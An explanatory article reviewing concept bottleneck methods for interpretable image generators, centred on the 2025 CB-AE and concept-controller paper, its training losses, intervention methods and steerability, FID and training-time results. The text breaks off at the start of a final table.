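# Lily Weng's post-hoc concept bottlenecks for interpretable image generators

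## Concept bottlenecks before 2025: from classifiers to image generators

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* is a paper by Akshay Kulkarni, Ge Yan, Chung-En Sun, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng of the University of California San Diego. It appeared in March 2025 and at that year's CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. It describes a small trained module that a user adds to an image generator without changing the generator's weights. The module lets the user see which concepts, or named properties such as "smiling" or "black wing", an image contains, and change them. It comes in two versions: a concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE), which translates the generator's internal numbers into concepts and back, and a concept controller (CC), which only reads the concepts.

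The idea comes from image classifiers, and several of the difficulties with the generator version showed up there first.

### Generators and latents

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into an image. Kulkarni and colleagues write it as a function g from noise z to an image x, and split it at some layer into two parts. The first part, g₁, computes a list of numbers called the latent from the noise, and the second, g₂, computes the image from the latent. In a small generator such as DCGAN, g₁ could be the first two layers and g₂ the rest. Ordinary training assigns no meaning to the entries of a latent, so a person cannot tell from them whether a generated face will smile.

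The two most relevant families of image generator here are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN has a generator and a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. The two networks train against each other, and the trained generator produces an image in one pass. To build a diffusion model, developers add a little random noise to training images at each of many steps and train a network to reverse the process. The network makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A diffusion model therefore has a new latent inside the network at every step, while a GAN has one per image.

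### The original concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a network that computes its output through an internal layer whose units each stand for a named concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its first part predicts ten clinical findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and its second part predicts the severity grade from those ten numbers alone. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can overwrite that number, an edit called an intervention, and the model updates the grade.

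In grading knees from 0 to 3, the best CBMs had an error of 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. They did worse on a harder task, identifying 200 bird species using 112 concepts, where the best CBM got 19.9% wrong and an ordinary network 17.5%. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted findings with the true ones, the knee error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But this improvement depended on how the model was trained. When they trained a version with very little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, its units matched their named concepts less closely, and inserting the true values made the grades slightly worse.

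"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tested an alternative that needs less training, a linear probe that predicts each concept from a finished network's activations. The probes were less accurate than a bottleneck (a concept error of 0.68 against 0.53 on knee X-rays), but the paper's main objection would apply even to a perfect probe. Knowing which combination of neurons predicts bone spurs does not show how to alter the activations to change only bone spurs. This objection is directly relevant to the concept controller of 2025, which also predicts concepts from a finished network's activations.

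CBMs also need concept labels for the training images, and a list of concepts may be incomplete. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel from the input straight to the output, but warned that a user could then no longer cleanly change one concept, since the side channel might also carry it.

### Doing without labels and retraining

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept an existing classifier frozen and built the bottleneck from its activations. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, from any dataset that had the labels, and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. A new image's score for "stripes" is how far its activations extend along the stripes direction, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the scores.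 Unlike a probe, which leaves the network's output unchanged, the post-hoc bottleneck is part of the computation that produces the prediction.

Where Yuksekgonul and colleagues had no labelled images, they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP encodes images and text as vectors in the same space, so a picture of a striped shirt should have a vector close to that of the word "stripes". A concept's name can therefore replace a set of labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, the original classifier scored 88.8%, a bottleneck built from labelled concepts 77.7%, and one built from CLIP's text vectors 83.3%. Adding a term computed directly from the activations raised the last figure to 87.4% but reopened a side channel around the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cautioned that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the "blue-whitish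 veil" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

The CLIP version had another limit: it worked only if the classifier was itself CLIP's image encoder. Weng's group removed that restriction. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from any trained classifier and proceed in four steps:

1. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the typical features, surroundings and superclasses of each class, and filter the answers into a list of concepts.
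2. They run every training image through the classifier and through CLIP, which yields a CLIP score for each image and concept.
3. They fit a linear layer on the classifier's activations so that each unit rises and falls across the images as CLIP's score for one concept does. The measure of fit is the cosine similarity of the two patterns after standardising them and cubing each entry, which gives most weight to the images where the concept is strongest. They delete units that score below 0.45.
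4. They fit a sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

No person labels any concepts. On ImageNet the result reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the unmodified network.

Accuracy of this kind is weak evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after, and some of the best arguments for this came from the same group. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found that concept predictions in earlier models often did not match the image, and that the concept lists included items such as "loud music", which no image can show. They also proved a theorem about bottlenecks with random weights. If the classifier's activations have d dimensions and the bottleneck has k units, the expected squared error in imitating any linear classifier with weights w is at most λ_max(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the activations' covariance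 matrix. The bound reaches zero when k equals d, so with enough units the final layer can match any linear classifier on the original activations, even though the "concepts" are meaningless. This is usually called information leakage.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes its labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free-text descriptions. A concept counts as present only if the detector draws a sufficiently confident box around it. They also limit the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class, which they call the Number of Effective Concepts. In *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand*, Bruch reports Weng's explanation that the limit forces a model to rely on relevant, understandable information and not on hidden correlations. With five concepts per class on ImageNet and a CLIP backbone, VLG-CBM scored 59.7%, Label-free CBM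 52.9% and random units 18.0%. But the limit does not always expose a random bottleneck. On the bird dataset with a ResNet-18 backbone, random units scored 68.9% at five concepts, well above Label-free CBM's 53.5% and not very far below VLG-CBM's 75.8%.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested all three post-hoc designs on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they had the true concepts. Every design classified almost perfectly when its final layer could adapt to whatever the units contained. When they replaced that layer with one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 54% for Label-free CBM with CLIP's labels and to 4% for VLG-CBM, where guessing gives about 3%. VLG-CBM would probably do better on real photographs, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural images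 and performs poorly on geometric shapes against a white background.

The result about label errors should generalise better. When Schmalwasser and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the true labels at random, accuracy under the correct rule stayed at 98%, because random errors cancel out in training. Errors that correlate with particular image features, such as reporting a boat wherever there is water, do not cancel out, so the unit learns them. The 2025 generator methods could learn the same kind of error, because they can use CLIP to produce their pseudo-labels (concept labels from another model instead of a person).

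### Where Weng places this work

Weng (2025) describes three lines of research in *Toward Trustworthy AI*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford that July: automated tools for explaining what goes on inside existing networks, inherently interpretable architectures, and a framework for evaluating explanations of neurons. The generator paper comes under the second, alongside Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and a concept bottleneck language model. That category fits the CB-AE better than the CC, which Kulkarni and colleagues mark as not inherently interpretable, because it is not part of the generator.

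The first two lines of work share a technique. In an earlier summary of her work, *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024), Weng presents CLIP-Dissect, a tool that describes in words what individual neurons do without needing concept-labelled data, and says that Label-free CBM builds on it. CLIP-Dissect scores how well a trained neuron matches a concept, and Label-free CBM uses such a score as the target for training new neurons.

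HDSI, Weng's institute at UC San Diego, presents her case for building concepts into models in *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy* (2025), an account of a National Science Foundation grant. She argues that methods that highlight important pixels give no deeper understanding of how a model processes information. The project aims to make models interpretable at the concept level by design, which should make errors easier to find and allow timely interventions where the stakes are high. Her examples are healthcare, transportation and criminal justice, where models mostly make decisions rather than generate images. For image generators, Kulkarni and colleagues' motive is to audit what a model generates and reduce biases and harms.

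She returns to the three lines in her abstract for Illinois Tech's *ECE Seminar Series*, where she says that interpretable architectures should make a model's decision process easier to understand and control. At EnCORE (2026), an interpretability workshop that Weng organised with Sanjoy Dasgupta, Kulkarni gave a talk titled "Interpretable-by-Design Generative Models".

### The concept bottleneck generative model

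An incomplete list of concepts is a much bigger problem in an image generator than in a classifier. Ten findings may be enough to grade arthritis, but no practical list can specify every strand of hair and every shadow in a portrait. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) therefore added a channel to the bottleneck for everything the named concepts leave out. Kulkarni and colleagues call this method, CBGM, the only earlier concept bottleneck for image generation. However, Ismail and colleagues cite a similar model, GlanceNets (2022), which puts a CBM inside a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns by compressing images and rebuilding them.

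CBGM works as follows. The part of the generator before the bottleneck outputs a vector h. For every concept, a small network computes two further vectors (embeddings) from h: w⁺ for the concept being present and w⁻ for its being absent. Another small network takes both and predicts the probability p that the concept is present. The layer then mixes them:

w = p·w⁺ + (1 − p)·w⁻

If p for "smiling" is 0.9, the mixture is 90% the "smiling" vector and 10% the "not smiling" vector. A separate network computes one more vector from h to represent the unknown concepts, and this vector has no assigned meaning. The layer joins all these vectors end to end, and the rest of the generator computes the image from them. To intervene, the user changes p, say to 0.1, and the generator computes the image using the new mixture.

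Training minimises a sum of three losses, L_task + αL_con + βL_orth, where α and β set the relative weights. L_task is the generator's usual loss, which differs between a GAN and a diffusion model. L_con, the concept loss, is the binary cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the true labels, and it is large when p is low for a concept that the image contains. L_orth, the orthogonality loss, is the absolute cosine similarity between each concept's mixed vector and the unknown vector, averaged over the concepts. It is zero when every mixed vector is at right angles to the unknown vector. Without this penalty, the side-channel problem from 2020 could recur, because the unknown channel could also carry the smile, and a user who changed p might see no change in the face.

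Ismail and colleagues removed one part at a time from a GAN version and measured steerability, which is the share of images without a given concept that a classifier judges to have it after an intervention. Steerability dropped by 14.6 percentage points without the concept loss, by 9.1 without the unknown channel and by 5.7 without the orthogonality loss. Removing the unknown channel also made the images much less realistic. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose to 44.1, while complete models on the same face dataset scored below 10. Each part contributes, but the orthogonality loss is only a partial safeguard against concept leakage, because two vectors at right angles can still carry related information. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this leakage as a limitation.

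Training needs labelled images because L_con requires a true answer for every concept in every training image. A GAN's generator normally starts from noise, for which no such answers exist, so the GAN version needs an extra encoder that turns a labelled real image into a latent. The generator's weights have to be trained along with the bottleneck because, after the mixing step, the later part of the generator must produce images from concept mixtures, which no existing generator accepts as input. Kulkarni and colleagues give a training time of 240 hours on a V100 processor for one diffusion model.

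Post-hoc classifiers had avoided both requirements, but this was easier because they need only a sparse linear layer after the bottleneck, which a developer can train from scratch. In a generator, a large part of the network follows the bottleneck. To keep those layers frozen, a developer needs a bottleneck that outputs the kind of latent they already accept.

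## How the two 2025 methods read and change concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues meet this requirement with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns an input into a shorter code and the other rebuilds the input from it. Their encoder, E, takes the latent w = g₁(z) and outputs a concept vector c. Their decoder, D, takes c and outputs w′, a latent of the same size and kind as w. With the pair in place between the two halves of the generator, the computation of an image changes from g₂(g₁(z)) to

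g₂(D(E(g₁(z))))

Training changes E and D but not g₁ and g₂. This is possible because D converts the concepts back into numbers that g₂ can already process, whereas the later layers in Ismail and colleagues' design must be trained on a new kind of input.

### What the bottleneck contains

The concept vector has two logits (raw scores) for every binary concept, for example one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". The softmax function turns each pair into probabilities that add up to one. A concept with N values has N logits, so hair colour (blonde, black, white or grey) has four.

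The vector also contains the unsupervised concept embedding, 40 numbers with no assigned meaning. Like the unknown channel in CBGM, it carries the information that the listed concepts leave out. The main experiments on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, use eight binary concepts, including "smiling", "heavy makeup" and "wavy hair". These concepts give 16 logits, so D has to rebuild the whole latent from 56 numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the embedding small so that the bottleneck would be much narrower than the latent.

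Some of the unnamed units in the embedding still have a recognisable meaning. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025, Appendix) generated 5,000 faces and looked at the ten that activated each unit most. The faces for one unit had earrings in common, and those for another had sunglasses, though neither was on the list of concepts.

E and D are small networks with four layers each. The layers are fully connected when the latent is a vector or a small grid, as in StyleGAN2, and convolutional when the grid is larger. A developer also has to choose where to split the generator to insert the CB-AE. In a DCGAN trained on faces, interventions worked best with the CB-AE near the middle and much less well near the output, where few layers remain through which a changed latent can affect the picture. Concept accuracy was reasonable at every position, so being able to read concepts at a given position doesn't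 guarantee that interventions will work well there.

### Training the encoder and decoder

Training the CB-AE requires no photographs. On a GAN, each training step starts from random noise, which g₁ turns into a latent w, and g₂ then turns w into an image x. The CB-AE also rebuilds w as w′, which gives a second image x′ = g₂(w′). Kulkarni and colleagues then apply three objectives.

**Reconstruction.** Adding the CB-AE should not spoil the pictures, so the rebuilt latent and image should match the originals:

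min over E and D: L_r1(w, w′) + L_r2(x, x′)

Both terms are mean squared errors. The image term is useful because some entries of a latent affect the image more than others, so a small error in an influential entry can visibly damage a face while hardly changing L_r1.

**Concept alignment.** The logits should match what the image shows. A separate model M looks at x and produces pseudo-labels ŷ = M(x), and training reduces the cross-entropy between these and the encoder's output:

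min over E: L_c(ŷ, c)

The labels describe x, the image from the unmodified generator, but the user of the finished model sees x′. The concept vector therefore describes the visible image correctly only to the extent that reconstruction has succeeded.

Kulkarni and colleagues tried three sources for M, which differ in how much human labelling they need:

| Source of pseudo-labels | How it works | Labelled photographs needed |
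|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifiers | ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise the concepts | A full labelled dataset |
| TIP | CLIP, adapted with a few labelled examples | 128 |
| CLIP alone | Compares the image with the names of the concepts | None for these concepts |

Most of the paper's experiments use the supervised classifiers, to make the comparison with CBGM fair. These classifiers were trained on labelled photographs, so those experiments still need labels, but for the classifier instead of the generator. Using CLIP alone is the only option that needs no labels, and it is the least accurate source.

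**Intervention.** The first two objectives do not train D to respond to a user's concept edits. The unnamed embedding could carry everything D needs to draw the mouth, in which case editing the "smiling" logits would do nothing.

Training therefore includes simulated edits. At each step the procedure picks a random concept and a random value for it, and edits c accordingly to get c_int. The decoder turns this into a latent, w_int = D(c_int), and g₂ computes an image, x_int = g₂(w_int). The target, ŷ_int, is the original set of pseudo-labels with only the chosen concept changed. Two cross-entropy losses compare the result with this target:

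min over E and D: L_i1(ŷ_int, M(x_int))

min over E and D: L_i2(ŷ_int, E(w_int))

L_i1 tests the altered image. Its training signal passes back through M and g₂ to D, but the weights of M and g₂ stay fixed. L_i2 sends the altered latent through the encoder again and tests whether E now detects the requested concepts. With L_i2 alone, D and E could learn a pattern in the latent that E detects as a smile but that doesn't change the face. L_i1 prevents this because it tests the image itself.

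However, L_i1 is only as reliable as M. If M labeled every open mouth as a smile, E would learn the same error, and D would learn to produce an open mouth when the user asked for a smile.

The target covers every named concept, so both losses also penalise an edit to the smile that makes a female face look male. Neither loss has a term for unnamed properties. If hair colour is not a named concept, an edit to the smile can also change the hair colour without directly increasing either loss.

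The intervention losses are also the only part of the CB-AE's training that discourages the embedding from encoding the named concepts. An intervention changes the concept logits but leaves the embedding's 40 unnamed numbers as they were. If those numbers still encoded "not smiling", the decoder would receive contradictory information and would tend to miss the target. Kulkarni and colleagues say that this implicitly encourages the embedding not to encode known concepts. CBGM penalizes such encoding explicitly, with an orthogonality loss.

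### Changing a concept by swapping logits

To intervene on a binary concept, the user swaps its two logits. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that g₁ produces a latent for which E gives these scores:

| Entry of the concept vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | −1.2 | 2.3 |
| Not smiling | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Male | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Female | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 unnamed numbers | unchanged | unchanged |

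The swap raises the softmax probability of "smiling" from about 3% to about 97% and leaves "female" at 82%. D computes a new latent from the edited vector, and g₂ generates the image from it, which should show a similar woman with a smile.

During training, the same swap would also produce a loss. Suppose M gives the new image a 60% probability of "smiling" and E gives the new latent 90%. The smile then contributes −ln 0.60 = 0.51 to L_i1 and −ln 0.90 = 0.11 to L_i2. The image's contribution is larger, so training would mainly adjust D to make the smile more visible. If M's probability for "female" also dropped from 95% to 70%, that concept's contribution to L_i1 would rise from 0.05 to 0.36, and training would also adjust D to keep the rest of the face as it was.

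To change a concept with several values, the user swaps the logit of the wanted value with the highest logit. For example, if the user wants white hair, which has a logit of −1.0, and black hair has the highest logit, 2.0, then white gets 2.0 and black gets −1.0. Blonde and grey keep their logits.

Swapping has the advantage that users don't have to choose a new value for a concept. In classifiers, a concept unit often outputs an unbounded score, and a user who wants to switch the concept on has to decide what that score should be. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual practice, which goes back to Koh and colleagues, is to use the 5th percentile of the unit's observed values for "absent" and the 95th for "present". That requires a record of the unit's values over many inputs. A swap reuses two numbers that E has just produced for this image,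 so the edited vector stays within a range D was trained on.

It also means that the strength of the edit depends on how confident E was. With logits of −0.1 and 0.1, a swap raises the probability of a smile only from 45% to 55%, and the face may barely change. If needed, the edit can go only part of the way to a swap, or beyond it. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with the formula (1 − α)c + αc_int, where α = 0 gives the original vector, α = 0.5 makes the two logits equal, and α = 1 gives the ordinary swap.

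The faces changed smoothly as α went from 0 to 1, which is some evidence that D learned more than a set of fixed responses. At α = 1.2 and 1.4, the target concept changed further, but hair or skin colour sometimes changed too. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that developers could use such side effects to find biases, since they may reveal which properties the generator has learned to associate.

### Searching for a better latent

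Swapping logits relies on D to produce a suitable latent for every image in a single pass. The paper's alternative, optimization-based intervention, leaves D out and searches for a small change δ to the original latent:

w* = w + δ, where δ minimises L_c(E(w + δ), c*) and no entry of δ is larger than 0.1 in either direction

Here c* is the set of concepts the user wants. The search uses a version of the fast gradient sign method and works as follows:

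1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Calculate, for each entry of the latent, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every entry by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, however strong or weak its effect.
4. Cut back any entry of δ that has gone beyond 0.1 or −0.1.
5. Repeat, for 50 rounds in all, and compute the image g₂(w*).

Kulkarni and colleagues borrowed the technique from adversarial attacks. An attacker uses it to change a photograph's pixels so slightly that a person notices nothing, but a classifier mislabels the picture. A user steering a generator wants the visible content to change, and the formula does not guarantee this. It contains E but neither g₂ nor M, so a search could end with E's output indicating a smile on a face that looks the same as before.

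Koh and colleagues made this objection to probes in 2020, arguing that a method for detecting a concept does not show how to alter it. But a latent differs from a photograph in that g₂ computes the picture from it, so making a latent resemble those of smiling faces should tend to produce a smile. Only tests on the resulting images can show how often it does. For every generator in the paper's tests, a separate classifier found the wanted concept more often after a search with the CB-AE's encoder than after a swap. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the search being tailored to each image, whereas D applies the same learned function to all of them.

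The limit of 0.1 is a compromise, because when Kulkarni and colleagues raised it, more interventions succeeded but the images became less realistic. Ten rounds gave about the same results as 50, but they kept 50 for images on which the search takes longer to converge.

### The concept controller

Because the search never uses D, a user who only wants to steer images this way has no reason to train it. Without D there is no latent to rebuild and no edited concept vector to decode, so the reconstruction and intervention losses go too. What remains is the concept controller, written Ω, a network with the same architecture as E. Its only training objective is concept alignment:

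min over Ω: L_c(ŷ, Ω(g₁(z)))

To steer an image, the user runs the same search with Ω in place of E. The CC takes less compute to train than the CB-AE and, with one task instead of several, usually predicts the concepts slightly better. But its training never uses altered images, and it has no equivalent of L_i1, the loss that ties the CB-AE's edits to what the picture shows.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, had arrived at much the same procedure for classifiers, and Kulkarni and colleagues cite it as independent work similar to the CC. Laguna and colleagues train a probe q to predict concepts from a frozen network's activations, using a small set of labelled examples. When a doctor corrects a finding on a chest X-ray, their method looks for new activations w′ that minimise

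λL_c(q(w′), c*) + d(w, w′)

and the rest of the network recomputes the diagnosis. The distance d, normally Euclidean, keeps the new activations close to the old ones, and λ sets how much agreement with the doctor counts against closeness. The CC replaces this adjustable penalty with a fixed limit on each entry.

Laguna and colleagues also address the possibility that a network will not respond to an edit. They define *intervenability* as the average drop in the classifier's prediction error after an intervention, and then fine-tune the network to increase it. In the simplest version, they train only the layers after the edited one, so those layers learn to use the concepts better and the probe's readings stay valid. For an image generator, this would mean retraining g₂. A CC keeps the generator frozen, so it has to rely on the influence the latent already has.

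Later work by two of the same researchers suggests that the gap between reading and steering concepts can be large. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of mostly zero values, each meant to represent one concept. They scored its 65,536 units on how well each matched a concept and on how reliably activating it made a vision-language model name that concept. About 20% were above average at matching a concept but below average at steering the model. These units came from unsupervised training on a different kind of model, so the figure does not apply to the CC, but it supports the objection of Koh and colleagues. To address the problem, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues deleted the least useful units and added a small concept autoencoder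 based on the CB-AE, trained with a cyclic loss to promote steerability.

### What each method explains

With the CB-AE in place, a GAN computes its image from the concept vector. If the vector gives "smiling" 97%, D and g₂ produce the face from that number, the other logits and the 40 unnamed numbers. This alone does not show how much of the face depends on the named part of the vector.

The CC is outside that path. It takes the same latent as g₂ and predicts concepts from it, but removing the CC leaves the image exactly the same, and a wrong prediction would not change it either. Kulkarni and colleagues accordingly say on their project page that the CC trades inherent interpretability for better steering, better images and faster training.

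The same distinction applies within the CB-AE, depending on how the user intervenes. After a swap, the generator computes the new image from the edited concepts, as g₂(D(c_int)). After a search, the final computation is g₂(w*), which uses neither D nor the concept vector. A CB-AE steered by search therefore explains the steered image in the same limited sense as a CC does.

### Changes for diffusion models

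A diffusion model needs a different training procedure, because it has a new latent at every denoising step and its g₂ outputs an estimate of the noise instead of a picture. Kulkarni and colleagues use the encoder half of the denoising network as g₁. They generate a set of images in advance, since producing them during training would be slow. At each training step they add a random amount of noise to one of these images and pass the result through g₁ to get the latent. The pseudo-label comes from the clean image, which M can still recognise.

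The amount of noise depends on a timestep between 0, a clean image, and 999, pure noise. Kulkarni and colleagues train the module only on timesteps from 0 to 400, because beyond that the images are too noisy for it to predict concepts. Generation runs from 999 down to 0, so the original model runs without the module until timestep 400 and with it after that. They use a sampler that covers the whole range in 50 steps, and roughly the last 20 use the module.

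This makes the concepts a less complete explanation of the image. When the CB-AE starts to operate, the model has already removed much of the noise, and some features of the face may be settled. Even after that, the sampler computes each new image from both the current noisy image and the noise estimate, and only the estimate passes through the concept vector. Part of a smile that has begun to form can therefore reach the final image without going through the bottleneck.

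## What the 2025 experiments showed about steering, quality and cost

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the CB-AE and the CC on nine combinations of generator and dataset. The generators were a basic GAN, two more advanced GANs (Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2), and a diffusion model, DDPM. Some were trained on faces from CelebA at 64×64 pixels or from its higher-quality version, CelebA-HQ, at 256×256. The others were trained on birds from CUB, the dataset of 200 species that Koh and colleagues used for their classifiers.

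Most of the face tests used the eight concepts that came closest to appearing in half the photographs, and one test used all 40 CelebA attributes. The bird tests used ten concepts, such as "black wing color" and "solid belly pattern". These choices follow the CBGM experiments so that the two methods' scores can be compared.

### Reading concepts

Concept accuracy is how often the module's predictions agree with a separate classifier run on the generated image. Kulkarni and colleagues measured it on 5,000 images per generator. They trained the separate classifiers on labelled photographs and made them larger and more accurate than the networks that supply the pseudo-labels. A module that reproduced the mistakes in its pseudo-labels would therefore score lower.

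The scores were 83% to 90% for faces and 72% to 81% for birds, where random guessing would get 50%. The CB-AE scored 86.0% on StyleGAN2 faces, although *CoCo-Bot* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) later reported only 74.4% for the same combination.

The CC was more accurate than the CB-AE in seven of the nine combinations, but never by more than about two points. The CB-AE was more accurate on both StyleGAN2 models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the CB-AE's training objectives are easier to balance on a GAN's clean latents than on a diffusion model's noisy ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the CC was more accurate on the basic GAN and Progressive GAN, which also have clean latents.

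No concept accuracy for CBGM is available for comparison, because Ismail and colleagues did not report one and Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce CBGM's results with its released code.

### Steering

To measure steerability, Kulkarni and colleagues looked for latents whose images the classifier gave a probability below 50% of showing the target concept. They intervened on each latent and counted how many of the new images the classifier assigned to the target. Each of the eight face concepts gives two targets, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", for a total of 16.

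The main comparison used 1,000 latents per target and three repetitions. In the table below, "swap" means exchanging a concept's logits, and "search" means optimization-based intervention.

| Steerability (%) | GAN, birds, 10 concepts | GAN, faces, 8 | GAN, faces, 40 | DDPM, birds, 10 | DDPM, faces, 8 | DDPM, faces, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBGM | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
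| CB-AE, swap | 19.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| CB-AE, search | 45.1 | 59.9 | 58.3 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| CC, search | 49.3 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

The new methods, CB-AE and CC, did better than CBGM in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Their scores hardly changed when the number of face concepts rose from eight to 40, while the score for ACGAN, an older kind of GAN that takes the desired attributes as an input, fell from 9.2% to 1.2%.

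The project page and abstract report an average gain of about 25%, meaning percentage points. A rise from 25.6% to 47.1% therefore counts as 21.5, although the relative increase is 84%. The average over all 18 comparisons in the table is 22 points. Most of that improvement comes from the search, which bypasses the concept vector when it computes the final image. Searching gained an average of 27 points with the CB-AE and 28 with the CC, while swapping logits in the CB-AE, which does send the image through the bottleneck, gained 12.

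On birds with a basic GAN, swapping did slightly worse than CBGM, at 19.9% against 21.3%. A larger test with 5,000 latents gave 20.9%, still below CBGM. The scores for individual face concepts on the basic GAN show more losses:

| Steerability (%) | High cheekbones | Male | Mouth open | Smiling | Wavy hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBGM | 9.8 | 53.7 | 8.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| CB-AE, swap | 48.1 | 35.0 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 27.6 |
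| CB-AE, search | 66.0 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 67.3 | 38.1 |
| CC, search | 50.9 | 54.8 | 78.5 | 53.8 | 23.4 |

On the diffusion model, all three methods improved on CBGM for every concept. On the GAN, only the CB-AE with search did. Swapping was well behind CBGM for "male", and both swapping and the CC were behind it for "wavy hair". In their appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues describe these results as "consistent improvements across all concepts", which is not true of swapping or the CC on the GAN.

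The comparison is uncertain because CBGM's scores come from different experiments. Kulkarni and colleagues copied them from the CBGM paper after failing to reproduce them. The two groups used different trained generators, and each trained its own classifiers for scoring. Ismail and colleagues also measured only how often they could turn a concept on, whereas the 2025 averages include turning concepts off.

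The different targets don't explain the gain. All five concepts in the table above were turned on, and across them CBGM averages 25.6%, the CB-AE 45.3% with swapping and 65.0% with search, and the CC 52.3%. The effect of the other differences is unknown, but it would have to be very large to cancel a lead of 25 points or more. The CB-AE's lead of about 10 points with swapping on diffusion models is less certain. For birds, CBGM's score on a diffusion model had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across three runs.

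Interventions that outperform CBGM still often fail. Across all nine combinations, with 5,000 latents per target, the average success rate was 29% for swapping, 48% for search with the CB-AE and 51% for search with the CC.

Swapping on StyleGAN2 birds had the lowest score, at 10.5%. The CB-AE's concept accuracy there was 81%, and searching with the same encoder succeeded 65.1% of the time. The encoder was evidently good enough to steer with, so the problem was probably in the decoder, which the search doesn't use.

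Resolution made less difference than the choice of generator. When Kulkarni and colleagues moved from 256×256 to 512×512 faces with Progressive GAN, scores fell from 29.3% to 26.5% for swapping and from 47.3% to 36.9% for the CC, but rose from 32.1% to 34.9% for search with the CB-AE. The kind of data may matter more. Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) found in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* that neither CBGM nor the CC consistently beat an ordinary conditional generator at changing one property of a molecule.

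### Image quality

The measure of quality is FID. To compute it, researchers pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network called Inception. They take the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the network's features for each set and calculate

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give zero. The score describes a whole set of images and depends on which real images the set is compared with, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable.

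For StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ, Kulkarni and colleagues report these scores:

| Images from | FID |
|---|---|
| Original StyleGAN2 | 7.66 |
| StyleGAN2 with the CB-AE, no intervention | 9.52 |
| The same, after a swap | 9.65 |
| Search with the CB-AE's encoder | 7.67 |
| Search with the CC | 7.65 |

Inserting the CB-AE made the images noticeably less realistic, with or without an edit, because it rebuilds every latent from 56 numbers. A search barely reduced realism, as one would expect from such small changes to the original latent.

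CBGM's FID was 9.1, against 9.0 for an ordinary StyleGAN2. Kulkarni and colleagues list the 9.1 under CelebA-HQ, but Ismail and colleagues measured it on the 64×64 version of CelebA, so comparing it with the CB-AE's 9.52 is less meaningful than comparing each method with its own baseline. CBGM raised FID by 0.1, while the CB-AE raised it by 1.86. On birds, CBGM raised it only from 16.4 to 16.7. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that CBGM preserves quality better and attribute this to its use of the generator's own training loss, which the CB-AE doesn't have.

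The summary table makes the CB-AE look somewhat better than its results on any single generator, because it pairs the 47.34% steerability of the basic GAN on CelebA with the FID of 9.52 from StyleGAN2. Steerability with swapping on that StyleGAN2 was 40.27%.

All the FID scores for the new methods are for StyleGAN2, and the advantage of search may not extend to diffusion models. In the DDPM examples in the appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues found that search produced lower-quality images than swapping did.

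### Training time and running time

The paper describes its training as "4-15× faster" than CBGM's. The ends of that range are roughly the average speedups for its two methods, 4.1 times for the CB-AE and 15.7 times for the CC, so a user of either method should expect a different range. Across the nine combinations, the speedup ranges from 2 to 8.1 times for the CB-AE and from 6.7 to 30.9 times for the CC.

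The following figures are for 256×256 faces. A V100-hour is an hour on one Nvidia V100, a processor that came out in 2017.

| | CBGM | CB-AE | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
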